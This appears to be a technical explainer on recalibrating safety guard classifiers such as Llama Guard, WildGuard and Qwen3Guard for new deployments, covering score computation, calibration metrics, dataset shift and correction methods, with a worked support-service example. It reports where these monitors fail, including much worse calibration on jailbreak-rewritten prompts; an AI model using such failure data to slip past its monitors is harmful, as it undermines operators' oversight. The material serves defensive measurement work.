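# Recalibrating a safety classifier for a new deployment with few labeled examples

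## What a guard model's score means and what changes in a new deployment

A guard model classifies messages to or from an AI system as safe or unsafe under a written policy. Operators of chatbots and similar products use one to screen the system's inputs, outputs, or both, and then block, log or review whatever it marks as unsafe. Many operators adopt a guard from a developer who trained it on examples labeled under the developer's rule for "unsafe", then run it on their own traffic under their own rule.

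The guard returns a score between 0 and 1, and the operator acts when the score reaches a cutoff. Recalibration means finding out what the score indicates in a new deployment. The operator labels a few hundred messages under the local rule, checks how often messages with a given score break that rule, and adjusts the scores or the cutoff accordingly. The way the guard produces the score helps explain why its meaning changes.

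### From logits to a score

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, described a design that many later guards share. They fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 to classify input in a fixed format. The input contains a numbered list of categories, with a description of what is safe and unsafe in each, and an instruction to judge either the user's message (prompt classification) or the AI system's reply (response classification). It also includes the conversation and the required output format. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it adds a line naming the violated categories.

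The score lies one step behind that word. Before a language model writes a token (a word or a piece of one), it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary: an unbounded number, higher for likelier tokens. Let $z_u$ and $z_s$ be the logits of "unsafe" and "safe" at the position of the verdict. Normalizing over these two tokens alone gives

$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_s}+e^{z_u}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_u-z_s)}}$$

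*OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) uses this formula. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) does too, substituting whatever pair of words a given guard answers with, such as "yes" and "no". The right-hand form, which also appears in *PSRT* (2025), shows that the score depends only on the difference between the logits. That difference is the log-odds of the score, ln(p/(1−p)), the scale on which most adjustments work. A difference of 0 gives a score of 0.5, 1.5 gives 0.82, and −3 gives 0.05.

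This calculation converts the relative weight of two words into a number between 0 and 1. It doesn't count how often messages are unsafe, so only data can show whether the number behaves like a probability.

*Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) distinguishes the two-token score from the probability the model gives the same word across its whole vocabulary. Its experiments use labels that are a single token for every model tested. If a tokenizer splits "unsafe" in two, the logit at the first position belongs to only a fragment of the word. The verdict's position in the output also affects how the score is read. Qwen3Guard, a family of guards from Alibaba's Qwen Team, writes its verdict inside a line of structured text. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) nevertheless reports ranking and calibration measures for it, which require a graded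 score. Wang and Li, who make a rival product, therefore go too far in arguing that this format makes a continuous threshold impossible.

Guards that write out their reasoning before the verdict are harder to recalibrate, because the reasoning usually determines the verdict before the guard outputs it. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of one such guard's scores were at 0 or 1. With false alarms allowed on only 1% of harmless content, the guard kept about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content. In the same tests, a guard that outputs only the label had a smooth spread of scores. An operator who expects to recalibrate should check the spread of a guard's scores before adopting it, because recalibration can't separate examples that have the same score.

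Hosted services return scores without logits. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide lists thirteen categories, each with its own score from 0 to 1. Inan and colleagues took the highest category score to get a single number from such services. This maximum can be used to rank content, but even if every category score were an exact probability, the maximum would only be a lower bound on the probability that at least one category applies.

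### Thresholds and error rates

The operator acts on any message that scores at or above the threshold. Wang and Li's platform offers presets of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Lowering the threshold catches more unsafe messages but also flags more harmless ones.

A hypothetical support service for people in distress handles 10,000 messages a day. It adopts a guard whose developer counted all talk of self-harm as unsafe, and by that definition 600 of the day's messages are unsafe. Many of the service's users come to talk about self-harm, so the service forbids only encouraging it or giving instructions for it. Under this narrower definition, 200 of the 600 messages are violations. The other 400 are allowed, as are the remaining 9,400. At a threshold of 0.5, the guard flags 90% of the 600 messages and 2% of the 9,400.

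By the developer's definition, then, the day looks like this:

- Prevalence, the share of traffic that is unsafe, is 6%.
- The miss rate, the share of unsafe messages that the guard fails to flag, is 10%, or 60 messages. (Recall is the complement, 90%.)
- The false positive rate, the share of safe messages that the guard flags, is 2%, or 188 messages.
- Precision, the share of flagged messages that are unsafe, is 540 out of 728, or 74%.

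Precision differs from the two error rates in that it depends on prevalence. With prevalence $\pi$, miss rate $m$ and false positive rate $f$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{(1-m)\,\pi}{(1-m)\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

The denominator is the share of all traffic that the guard flags, here 7.28%. If half the messages were unsafe and the guard's two error rates stayed the same, its precision would be 98%. Developers' data are often closer to that balance than to a support service's traffic. For example, 48% of the 13,997 prompts that Inan and colleagues' annotators labeled for Llama Guard were unsafe. Precision on a balanced benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision in a deployment where unsafe messages are rare, even if the guard's error rates are the same in both.

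### Calibration and discrimination

A score is calibrated when, for every $p$, the probability of the positive class among cases with score $p$ equals $p$ (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026, *CalArena*). For example, about 30% of the messages that a calibrated guard model scores at 0.3 should be violations.

Discrimination is how well the scores rank violations above allowed messages, regardless of the scores' actual values. A guard can discriminate well without being calibrated. For example, cubing every score, so that 0.5 becomes 0.125, leaves the ranking unchanged, and every trade-off between misses and false alarms is still available at a different threshold. But scores that were calibrated before no longer are. *Safety Reconstructed* reports a similar problem in Qwen3Guard, which ranks unsafe examples well but has unreliable confidence. Liu and colleagues found that another guard,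 WildGuard, had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9% on prompts that attackers had written to get past safeguards.

That last figure is an expected calibration error, or ECE, the most common measure. To compute it one sorts the $N$ messages into bins by score, often 10 or 15 bins of equal width, and compares the average score in each bin with the share of its messages that are unsafe:

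$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{y}_b - \bar{s}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of messages in bin $b$, $\bar{s}_b$ their average score, and $\bar{y}_b$ the unsafe share.

Liu and colleagues use a variant that compares the guard's confidence in its verdict, safe or unsafe, with how often the verdict is right. This variant can mislead an operator who wants the probability of a violation. Suppose half of all messages score 0.9 and 80% of these are unsafe, while the other half score 0.1 and none are unsafe. Every score is too high by 0.1. But the guard's confidence in its verdict is 0.9 for every message, and its verdicts are right for 80% of the first half and all of the second, or 90% overall. The variant therefore gives an error of zero, while the formula above gives 0.1.

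Both versions share a weakness that Berta and colleagues stress: they ignore discrimination. Let the support service discard its guard and give every message a score of 0.06, the developer's prevalence. The ECE is zero, and the score is useless. The Brier score exposes the trick. It is the average squared distance between the score and the label $y_i$, which is 1 for an unsafe message and 0 for a safe one:

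$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i-y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The score is proper, meaning that stating the true probability minimizes its expected value, and it penalizes both poor calibration and poor discrimination. The constant 0.06 has a Brier score of 0.056. The service could instead use only the guard's flags, giving each flagged message 0.742 and each unflagged one 0.0065, the shares of unsafe messages in the two groups. The ECE would again be zero, but the Brier score would fall to 0.020. The Brier score also depends on prevalence, and even a useless constant gets a low score when violations are rare, so comparisons make sense only between scores for the same messages under the same labels.

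### Different inputs, different prevalence, a different definition

Calibration is always relative to a particular definition of a violation and a particular body of traffic. Kivlichan's announcement of OpenAI's current moderation model, *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, describes its scores as more accurate probabilities that content violates "the relevant policies", which are OpenAI's. The traffic matters because a classifier cannot in general be well calibrated for two samples that differ in the prevalence of positives (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023, *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*).

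The joint distribution of message $x$ and label $y$ can change between developer and operator. It factors as both $P(y \mid x)P(x)$ and $P(x \mid y)P(y)$, and the standard classification sorts shifts by which of these factors change. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) compiled this classification from a scattered literature. The version below follows the fuller scheme of González and colleagues.

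| Change | Messages, $P(x)$ | Share unsafe, $P(y)$ | Messages within each class, $P(x \mid y)$ | Label of a given message, $P(y \mid x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different inputs (covariate shift) | changes | may change | changes | same |
| Different prevalence (label shift) | changes | changes | same | changes |
| Different definition (concept shift) | same | usually changes | changes | changes |

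Scores can lose their calibration even when only the inputs change, which is in theory the mildest case. The operator's users might write in another language or at greater length, while each message would still get the same label under the developer's rule. A guard only approximates $P(y \mid x)$, and the approximation may be poor for messages that were scarce in its training data. Calibration can also fail because the mix of messages changes. Suppose two kinds of message both score 0.5, but one is unsafe 80% of the time and the other 20%. In equal numbers, they average 50% and the score is calibrated. If the second kind is three times as common as the first in the new traffic, the average drops to 35%, although no message has changed its label.

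When only the prevalence changes, safe and unsafe messages each look the same as before, but their proportions differ. This changes $P(y \mid x)$, so an ambiguous message is less likely to be unsafe where unsafe messages are rare. The proportions in the training data also affect a guard's labels. In preliminary experiments for the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), doubling the proportion of safe training examples changed the label of some borderline test messages from "unsafe" to "safe".

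Pure label shift is probably uncommon for guards. Moreno-Torres and colleagues confine it to problems where the class causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, whereas an annotator assigns a policy label by reading the message and applying a rule. Label shift is still a fair approximation if, say, more users with harmful aims arrive and write much as earlier ones did. It fails when the mix of unsafe messages changes. Of the 6,769 unsafe prompts in Llama Guard's labeled data, 3,915 concerned criminal planning and only 89 concerned suicide or self-harm. At a support service those proportions would be closer to the reverse, so its unsafe messages would not resemble the developer's.

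If a new deployment defines "unsafe" differently, the same message may need a different label. Policies can differ enough to change many labels. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, a 2026 benchmark paper, applied five policies to the same 62 pairs of images, and the share labeled unsafe ranged from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest. Among text guards, *ExpGuard* (2026) describes two versions of Aegis-Guard, one that treats content marked "needs caution" as unsafe and one that treats it as safe. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which the operator can count as either safe or unsafe. For its largest version, counting controversial prompts as unsafe gave an F1 score of 91.4 on a benchmark with a strict policy (Aegis) and 68.8 on one with a permissive policy (OpenAI's moderation set). With the same model and prompts, counting them as safe gave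 76.0 and 81.3.

Self-harm is one of the topics on which published rules disagree. Under Llama Guard's guidelines, a reply to someone who expresses an intent to self-harm is inappropriate if it does not link to health resources, even if it is entirely supportive. Qwen3Guard's policy covers content that advocates self-harm, directly encourages it or details methods, which is close to the support service's local definition. OpenAI gives separate scores for self-harm in general, for stated intent, and for encouragement or instructions. A service like the one in the example might use the last of these, but OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports that the model's area under the precision-recall curve, a summary of precision across all thresholds, is 0.673 for that category and 0.841 for self-harm in general. Rarity alone may explain part of the gap, because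 this measure tends to fall as a class gets rarer.

Actual deployments tend to combine all three changes. Moreno-Torres and colleagues called the problem of a simultaneous change in $P(x)$ and $P(y \mid x)$ impossible to solve. González and colleagues conclude that even a change of definition alone requires some further learning, possibly from new labeled examples. The operator's few hundred labels are used for this learning.

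At the support service, only the definition changes, since the developer's rule and the local rule apply to the same 10,000 messages. Prevalence falls from 6% to 2%, but this is not label shift, because the 400 messages that talk about self-harm without encouraging it are now in the allowed class and change its makeup. At most 200 of the guard's 728 daily flags can be correct under the local definition.

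## How well unadjusted scores fit new data, and what can be done without labels

An operator's simplest option is to read the guard's unadjusted scores as probabilities. Liu and colleagues tested how well this works for nine guards on twelve public datasets. Six of the guards classify both prompts and responses: three versions of Llama Guard, two of Aegis-Guard, and WildGuard. The other three, MD-Judge and two classifiers from the red-teaming benchmark HarmBench, classify only responses. Each dataset has its own rule for "unsafe", and the researchers reduced all labels to safe or unsafe. They measured the variant of ECE based on confidence in the verdict, using 15 bins.

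WildGuard had the lowest average error on prompts, 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, 11.4%. The highest averages were 28.5% on prompts, for the first Llama Guard, and 28.0% on responses, for HarmBench's Llama-based classifier. A published average is weak evidence about any one operator's traffic, because the same guard's error varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's error was 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 handwritten harmful prompts, and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation set. It was 19.7% even on test prompts from WildGuardMix, the collection WildGuard's developers built for it.

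### Too much confidence, and sometimes too little

Liu and colleagues describe safety classifiers as generally overconfident. On the WildGuardMix prompts, most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%, and too many of them were wrong to justify it. The Llama Guard versions mostly erred toward "safe". The original Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the unsafe prompts and flagged only 2.4% of the safe ones. But the two Aegis-Guards and MD-Judge were not overconfident on the same prompts.

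Attacks make calibration much worse, at least for prompts. On HarmBench prompts rewritten by automated jailbreak methods, the six guards had calibration errors between 34.9% (WildGuard, whose F1 was 92.8%) and 69.3%. Each had a lower error on the responses to those prompts, where the average over all nine guards was 20.3%.

Most of WildGuard's calibration error here must come from underconfidence. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of its verdicts were wrong. Even if it had been fully confident in every wrong verdict, these would add no more than 13.4 points to the calibration error. At least 21.5 points must therefore come from correct verdicts in which its confidence was too low, at most about 75% on average. Softening the scores, the usual fix for overconfidence, would make them fit these verdicts worse.

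On HarmBench's 239 original prompts, all of them unsafe, Llama Guard missed 49.8% and had a calibration error of 68.1%. With about half the verdicts right, the error can be that large only if confidence was much higher on the prompts it missed than on those it caught, so the scores as a whole were too far toward "safe".

A response guard's calibration also varies with the model that wrote the response. When Liu and colleagues split the HarmBench responses by the model that wrote them, WildGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 9.2% on responses from Qwen to 37.3% on those from Koala. They suggest that guards trained on one model's responses generalize poorly to others. Some of the spread is probably noise, since each of the ten groups had only 33 to 69 responses, and ECE tends to come out too high in small samples. Still, replacing the chatbot that a guard monitors may change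 the guard's calibration, even if the guard itself stays the same.

### Guards of 2025 and 2026

The nine guards date from 2023 and 2024, and later measurements give little reason to think newer guards have solved the problem. *Safety Reconstructed* compares old and new guards on seven datasets that its own guard had not trained on. Llama Guard 4 had an average calibration error of 12.7%, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 had 11.8%, and the three sizes of Qwen3Guard had 13.8% to 16.6%. The older Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard did better, with 9.5% and 10.9%. LLaDA-Guard, which the paper introduces, had the lowest error, 8.8%. Instead of predicting a verdict word, it compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the text.

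ECE can also fail to show how bad the worst errors are. The same comparison reports the negative log-likelihood, which averages −ln of the probability given to the correct label and so grows very large for confident mistakes. Llama Guard 4 had 1.69, far worse than the 0.69 from always answering 0.5. Llama Guard 3 had 0.47, although the two models' calibration errors differ by only three points.

*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower calibration errors for the smallest Qwen3Guard, between 2.1% and 9.3% on eight standard tests. On OpenAI's moderation set it reports 4.5%, while *Safety Reconstructed* reports 28.8% for the same guard. The F1 scores also differ, at 78.8 and 66.1, and the lower one comes from counting Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe. If the two papers treated that label differently, that would explain much of the gap, and the choice of definition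 would have changed the calibration error by more than 20 points. It can't explain all the differences between the papers, because on BeaverTails, a set of labeled responses, the F1 scores nearly agree but the calibration errors are 2.1% and 10.5%. The two groups must also have run or scored the guard differently.

Pham and colleagues' more important result is that guards can be poorly calibrated on unfamiliar inputs. The same small Qwen3Guard had a calibration error of 49.2% on records of AI agents using tools, and 41.4% and 39.5% on two benchmarks in which the guard judges whether each case violates the policy supplied with it. These benchmarks are closer to an operator's situation than the standard tests are. Guards built for such inputs did well on some of them and badly on others. For example, PolicyGuard-4B had an error of 8.2% on one policy benchmark and 45.0% on the agent records.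 All six open guards that the researchers compared with their own had errors above 30% on at least one of the three benchmarks.

General-purpose language models asked for a safety verdict were, on average, less well calibrated than dedicated guards in *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), which tested both on the same items, half of them harmful. Six general-purpose models averaged a calibration error of 20.5%, while four dedicated guards from 2024 ranged from 7.6% to 17.8%. Two of the guards had trained on data that overlapped with the tests; without the overlapping cases, the guards averaged about 13%. Good calibration did not ensure that a guard missed few harmful items. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, a guard from Google, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of them.

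### Why reasoning drives scores to 0 and 1

Guards that write out their reasoning first have a special difficulty: nearly all their scores can lie at 0 or 1, as *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* found for one of them. The cause lies in what the score is conditioned on. Let $c$ be the text of the reasoning. The probability that the guard will call message $x$ unsafe is an average over everything it might write:

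$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid x) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,P(\text{unsafe} \mid x, c)$$

The guard writes only one reasoning text $c$, so the operator sees $P(\text{unsafe} \mid x, c)$ for that text instead of this average. If the text ends with the conclusion that the message is harmful, the next word is almost certain to be "unsafe", however doubtful the case was at the start.

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), researchers at Apple, observed this in *Reasoning's Razor*. They interrupted a model after each token of its reasoning and recorded the probability of "unsafe" at that point. For one harmless message, it climbed from 9% to 99%. Averaged over all the false alarms, the probability also rose steadily and ended close to 1. Some rise was inevitable because they selected cases that ended as false alarms, but a false alarm doesn't require a score that high.

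The same team fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 on safety data that included reasoning, then ran it with and without the reasoning step. Reasoning improved accuracy across nine safety tests. With reasoning, the guard caught 76.9% of unsafe content at a threshold of 0.5, but it also flagged 15.3% of safe content. At a threshold high enough to flag only 1% of safe content, it caught just 13.8% of unsafe content, compared with 40.0% without reasoning. Many false alarms had scores as high as the correct detections, so a threshold strict enough to exclude them also excluded most of the detections.

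Having the guard reason several times and averaging the scores is unlikely to recover the average in the formula. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, two independently sampled chains of reasoning led to different verdicts for only 2.5% of text inputs and 7.8% of images, so for most messages the average would still lie near 0 or 1. Each extra sample would also take about ten seconds on the hardware in that test. Chegini and colleagues had more success combining the score from a run with reasoning and the score from a run without it, which preserved both the higher accuracy and the recall at strict thresholds.

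A guard that outputs only a label may start out much better calibrated than one that reasons first. The label-only guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* had a calibration error of 4.3%. But leaving out the reasoning doesn't guarantee good calibration, since the Llama Guards also answer directly and are overconfident.

### Two corrections that need no labels

If a classifier's scores lean toward "safe" or "unsafe" overall, an operator could try to measure the lean and subtract it. Liu and colleagues tried two ways of doing this without labeled examples.

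Contextual calibration measures the lean on an input with no content:

1. Give the guard its usual instructions with a single space in place of the message, and record the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe".
2. For each real message, divide the probability of "unsafe" by the blank input's probability of "unsafe", and do the same for "safe".
3. Rescale the two results so that they add up to 1.

Batch calibration replaces the blank input with real traffic. The operator runs the guard on a batch of unlabeled messages, averages the probability of each verdict over the batch, and divides each message's probabilities by those averages. Liu and colleagues used each entire test set as the batch.

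Both methods do the same thing on the log-odds scale. If $p$ is a message's score and $q$ is the reference score (the blank input's score or the batch average), then

$$\text{corrected log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Every message's score shifts by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change, and a threshold of 0.5 on the shifted scores is equivalent to a threshold of $q$ on the original scores. A constant shift can correct scores that are too high or too low overall, but not scores that are too extreme in both directions.

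The table gives the average calibration error in percent, before and after each correction.

| Guard | Prompts, unadjusted | Prompts, contextual | Prompts, batch | Responses, unadjusted | Responses, contextual | Responses, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 25.8 | 29.1 | 22.7 | 19.1 | 20.5 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 20.0 | 24.1 | 23.2 | 30.2 | 23.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 21.3 | 24.0 | 30.6 | 23.7 |
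| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 22.7 | 21.7 | 29.5 | 26.1 | 19.0 | 23.3 |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 22.0 | 21.8 | 28.7 | 19.4 | 20.0 | 22.1 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 24.1 | 21.3 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 18.6 |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | – | 28.0 | 38.4 | 27.6 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | – | 17.8 | 26.5 | 19.0 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | – | 11.4 | 33.3 | 14.6 |

Liu and colleagues are too generous in calling contextual calibration "impressively effective" for prompts. It lowered the average error for five of the six guards, but only by 0.2 to 2.9 points, and it raised WildGuard's by almost 10. Two of the seven prompt datasets also contain no safe prompts, so any shift toward "unsafe" looks like an improvement on them. On the five datasets with both classes, contextual calibration helped only the first Llama Guard and the Defensive version of Aegis-Guard, and the average error over all six guards rose from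 18.8% to 20.7%.

The correction can increase error, as it did for WildGuard on some datasets. WildGuard gave the blank input a 99.5% probability of being safe, so $q$ was 0.005, and the correction turned a score of 0.01 into 0.67. Its error fell almost to zero on the two all-unsafe datasets, but rose from 19.8% to 39.0% on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts of which 13% are unsafe, and from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation set.

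Contextual calibration comes from tasks such as sorting texts by topic, where an empty text is no evidence for any label, so a model that prefers one label for it is plausibly biased. In moderation, an empty message is harmless and a guard's score near 0 is correct, but contextual calibration moves that score to exactly 0.5.

Another complication is that a guard's judgment of a response depends partly on the prompt before it. When Liu and colleagues replaced the response with a space, the three Llama Guards gave "safe" an average probability of 62% to 63% after safe prompts but only 16% to 29% after unsafe ones. No single blank input can measure a bias that varies this much. *Safety Reconstructed* found the same dependence in a newer guard, Qwen3Guard, which flagged identical safe responses 42 percentage points more often after unsafe prompts than after safe ones. This dependence may be why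 contextual calibration made seven of the nine guards worse on responses and nearly tripled MD-Judge's error.

Contextual calibration produced one clearly favorable result. When Pham and colleagues applied it to their own small guard on the agent and policy benchmarks, the average error was 15.3%, against 30.0% for the version trained without a calibration objective. That is a large improvement from one blank input, but it was for only one guard, and the method gave no way to predict that it would help this guard and harm WildGuard.

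Batch calibration raised the average error on prompts for all six guards. Liu and colleagues conjecture that unbalanced classes were responsible, and the algebra supports this. If a guard's scores are already perfectly calibrated, their average equals the prevalence, and the correction shifts every score unless the prevalence is one half. At the support service, where 6% of messages are unsafe under the developer's definition, calibrated scores would average 0.06. Batch calibration would raise a correct score of 0.06 to 0.5 and a correct score of 0.3 to 0.87.

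The results for individual datasets fit this explanation closely. On SafeRLHF, a set of 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe responses, batch calibration improved seven guards and left two unchanged. On ToxicChat, it made all six guards worse, raising one guard's error from 8.2% to 27.9%. Since violations are rare in most deployments, an operator's traffic will usually resemble ToxicChat more than SafeRLHF.

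Neither method uses any information about what the operator forbids, a limitation that matters even more for an operator with a local definition. If two services had the same traffic and the same guard, but one banned all talk of self-harm and the other banned only encouragement and instructions, both would get the same corrected scores, which could be right for at most one of them.

### A borrowed temperature and a local one

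Temperature scaling addresses overconfidence by dividing every log-odds by one constant, fitted on labeled examples. An operator without labels could fit the constant on a public dataset instead. Liu and colleagues tried this with XSTest, a set of 450 prompts designed to catch guards that flag harmless wording, and applied the result to the other datasets. For prompts, the average error changed by less than one point for five of the six guards. The sixth, the original Llama Guard, improved from 28.5% to 26.3%, but nearly three quarters of that gain came from XSTest itself, which was part of the average. Scaling helped more with responses, lowering the average error for eight of the nine guards. The error rose from 11.4% to 14.5% for MD-Judge, which was not overconfident to begin with.

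They then fitted the temperature on 100 examples from WildGuardMix's training data and tested it on the same collection's test set:

| Content judged | Guard | Error unadjusted (%) | With XSTest temperature | With in-domain temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Llama Guard | 28.6 | 26.0 | 19.9 |
| Prompts | Llama Guard 2 | 26.8 | 26.0 | 19.9 |
| Prompts | Llama Guard 3 | 20.5 | 20.4 | 16.4 |
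| Responses | Llama Guard | 14.2 | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Responses | Llama Guard 2 | 12.8 | 13.6 | 9.8 |
| Responses | Llama Guard 3 | 11.1 | 13.0 | 8.6 |

The 100 in-domain examples lowered the error in all six comparisons, by 2.5 to 8.7 points. The borrowed temperature lowered it by at most 2.6 points and raised it for two of the three guards on responses. The experiment covers only three related guards and a single sample of 100, so the exact gains are uncertain.

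After temperature scaling, calibration error on prompts was still between 16% and 20%. This is expected for guards that lean toward "safe", because a temperature moves all scores toward 0.5 or all scores away from it, and can't move any across it. Temperature scaling works better when the problem is mostly overconfidence. Hu fitted a temperature for each general-purpose model on half of about 1,400 items, and calibration error on the other half fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Calibration error for the label-only guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* fell from 4.3% to 1.5%.

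In the WildGuardMix experiment, the 100 examples were the same kind of messages as the test set and were labeled by the same rule. To get the same match, an operator has to label messages from the new deployment's traffic using that deployment's labeling rule.

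## What score adjustment can and cannot repair when definitions differ

Local labels make calibration attainable under any definition. Let $S$ be the guard's score for a message, and let $Y$ be 1 if the message is a violation and 0 if the operator allows it. The quantity to estimate is

$$r(s) = P(Y = 1 \mid S = s)$$

For any rule an operator might write, $r(s)$ is the share of violations among messages with score $s$. The operator can estimate it by labeling a sample and counting violations at each score level. Replacing every score $s$ with $r(s)$ gives calibrated probabilities by construction.

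Messages with the same score still can't be told apart, and the Brier score shows how much this costs. For any function $g$ of the score,

$$E\big[(g(S)-Y)^2\big] = E\big[(g(S)-r(S))^2\big] + E\big[r(S)\,(1-r(S))\big]$$

Choosing $g = r$ reduces the first term to zero. The second term doesn't contain $g$, so no adjustment changes it. It is large when messages with the same score are a mix of violations and allowed messages, and only more information about the messages can reduce it.

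Precision has a similar limit. It is the average of $r(s)$ over the flagged messages, so it can't exceed the highest value of $r$, whichever scores the operator chooses to flag. If $r$ rises with the score, the guard's ranking is already the best that the score allows. If $r$ falls somewhere, ranking messages by $r(s)$ instead of $s$ is an improvement, but it still can't separate messages with the same score.

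### How a local rule can relate to the score

The simplest change of definition moves the cutoff for what counts as unsafe along a scale of severity that the guard's score already follows. Suppose a developer counted every threat as unsafe, including veiled ones, and a game studio forbids only explicit threats. If the guard's score rises with severity, $r(s)$ still rises with $s$, and the studio only needs a higher threshold. *PAM* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues, 2026) trains a moderation filter to predict a degree of compliance from 1 to 5, partly so that strict and lenient deployments can set different thresholds on the same scale. Changing the threshold may work less well for a guard that learned only from the labels "safe" and "unsafe", because nothing in such training pushes explicit threats to score higher than veiled ones, and both may score near 1.

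A new threshold doesn't help much when the local rule drops a category or adds one. Messages in a dropped category keep their high scores and mix with the remaining violations, which limits precision. Violations in an added category may score like ordinary traffic, in which case the operator can't catch half of them without also flagging about half of the ordinary traffic.

Roblox, an online game platform, forbids many things that general-purpose guards don't cover, such as directing users off the platform or asking for donations. Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, tested guards on 2,872 exchanges that policy experts had labeled under Roblox's rules. WildGuard had an F1 score of 15.1% and Llama Guard 3 had 3.5%. Because 31% of the exchanges were violations, flagging every exchange would have given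 an F1 of 47%, and Llama Guard 3's score means it caught fewer than 8% of the violations. These figures come from one threshold per guard, so the guards' scores might still rank violations above permitted exchanges, but a guard with no category for donation requests is unlikely to rank them well.

A local rule can also apply mainly to messages with middling scores. A support service might forbid veiled hints that draw other users into private chats about methods, but send explicit statements of suicidal intent to a crisis line without counting them as violations. Explicit statements would score near 1, ordinary messages near 0, and hints in between. The share of violations might then be 1% below a score of 0.2, 30% between 0.2 and 0.7, and 3% above 0.7. Any single threshold that catches the hints also flags the explicit statements, so the service should instead act on scores from 0.2 to 0.7.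 It has to estimate $r(s)$ separately for each range of scores, because Platt scaling and isotonic regression normally fit a curve that never falls as the score rises.

### The support service's flags

The support service from the earlier example has narrowed the self-harm category to encouragement and instructions. Assume that the guard scores these messages and other talk of self-harm alike, flagging 90% of each at a threshold of 0.5.

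| Kind of message | Per day | Flagged | Developer's definition | Local definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement or instructions | 200 | 180 | unsafe | violation |
| Other talk of self-harm | 400 | 360 | unsafe | allowed |
| Everything else | 9,400 | 188 | safe | allowed |
| Total | 10,000 | 728 | 600 unsafe | 200 violations |

Of the 728 flags, 540 are correct by the developer's definition, a precision of 74%, but only 180 are correct by the local definition, a precision of 25%. The miss rate is 10% under both definitions, but the false positive rate rises from 2% under the developer's definition to 5.6% under the local one, or 548 of 9,800 allowed messages. The scores are the same under both definitions, so unlabeled traffic gives no sign of the change.

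Raising the threshold helps very little. Let $q(s)$ be the probability that a message with score $s$ is unsafe by the developer's definition. One third of those messages are violations at every score, and no other messages are, so

$$r(s) = \tfrac{1}{3}\,q(s) \le \tfrac{1}{3}$$

No threshold makes automatic blocking precise for this service. Even if the threshold were so strict that every flagged message concerned self-harm, the service would still block two allowed messages for every violation.

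Calibration is still worthwhile. Suppose the service uses only the flags and gives each message the developer's probability, 0.742 if flagged and 0.0065 if not. These values have a Brier score of 0.033 against local labels, worse than the 0.020 from giving every message the local prevalence of 0.02. Replacing them with the local shares, 0.247 for flagged messages and 0.002 for the rest, lowers the score to 0.016. The remaining 0.016 comes entirely from the term that adjustment can't change.

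The calibrated values also help in deciding whether to use the guard for human review or automatic blocking. A reviewer finds a violation in one of every four flagged messages, compared with one in fifty in unsorted traffic. Automatic blocking makes sense only if the service considers a missed violation at least twice as bad as a wrongly blocked message, because even at the highest possible calibrated probability, two messages are wrongly blocked for each violation. A service for people in distress might well decide against automatic blocking for that reason.

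The one-third limit depends on the guard scoring both kinds alike. If encouragement tends to score higher than other talk of self-harm, the highest values of $r(s)$ could be well above one third.

### How far labels depend on the policy

The effect of a new definition depends on how many messages the old and new definitions treat differently. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PolicyShiftBench, a benchmark built from such disagreements. It contains 2,000 cases, each pairing one of 265 images with a set of policies. Three vision-language models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows nudity or a medical setting. Fixed rules then turned the majority answers into "block" or "pass" under each policy. For example, a policy for medical education passes nudity that a family-safe policy blocks.

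Of the 265 images, 262 appear in the benchmark with both labels. The researchers chose cases near policy boundaries, so this isn't an estimate of how often labels would change in ordinary traffic. The benchmark is more useful for showing how guards behave at those boundaries. Its Policy Shift Score, from 0 to 100, uses pairs of cases with the same image but different correct labels, and a guard gets credit only if it labels both correctly. A guard that ignored the policy would give both cases the same score, so it would get no credit at any threshold.

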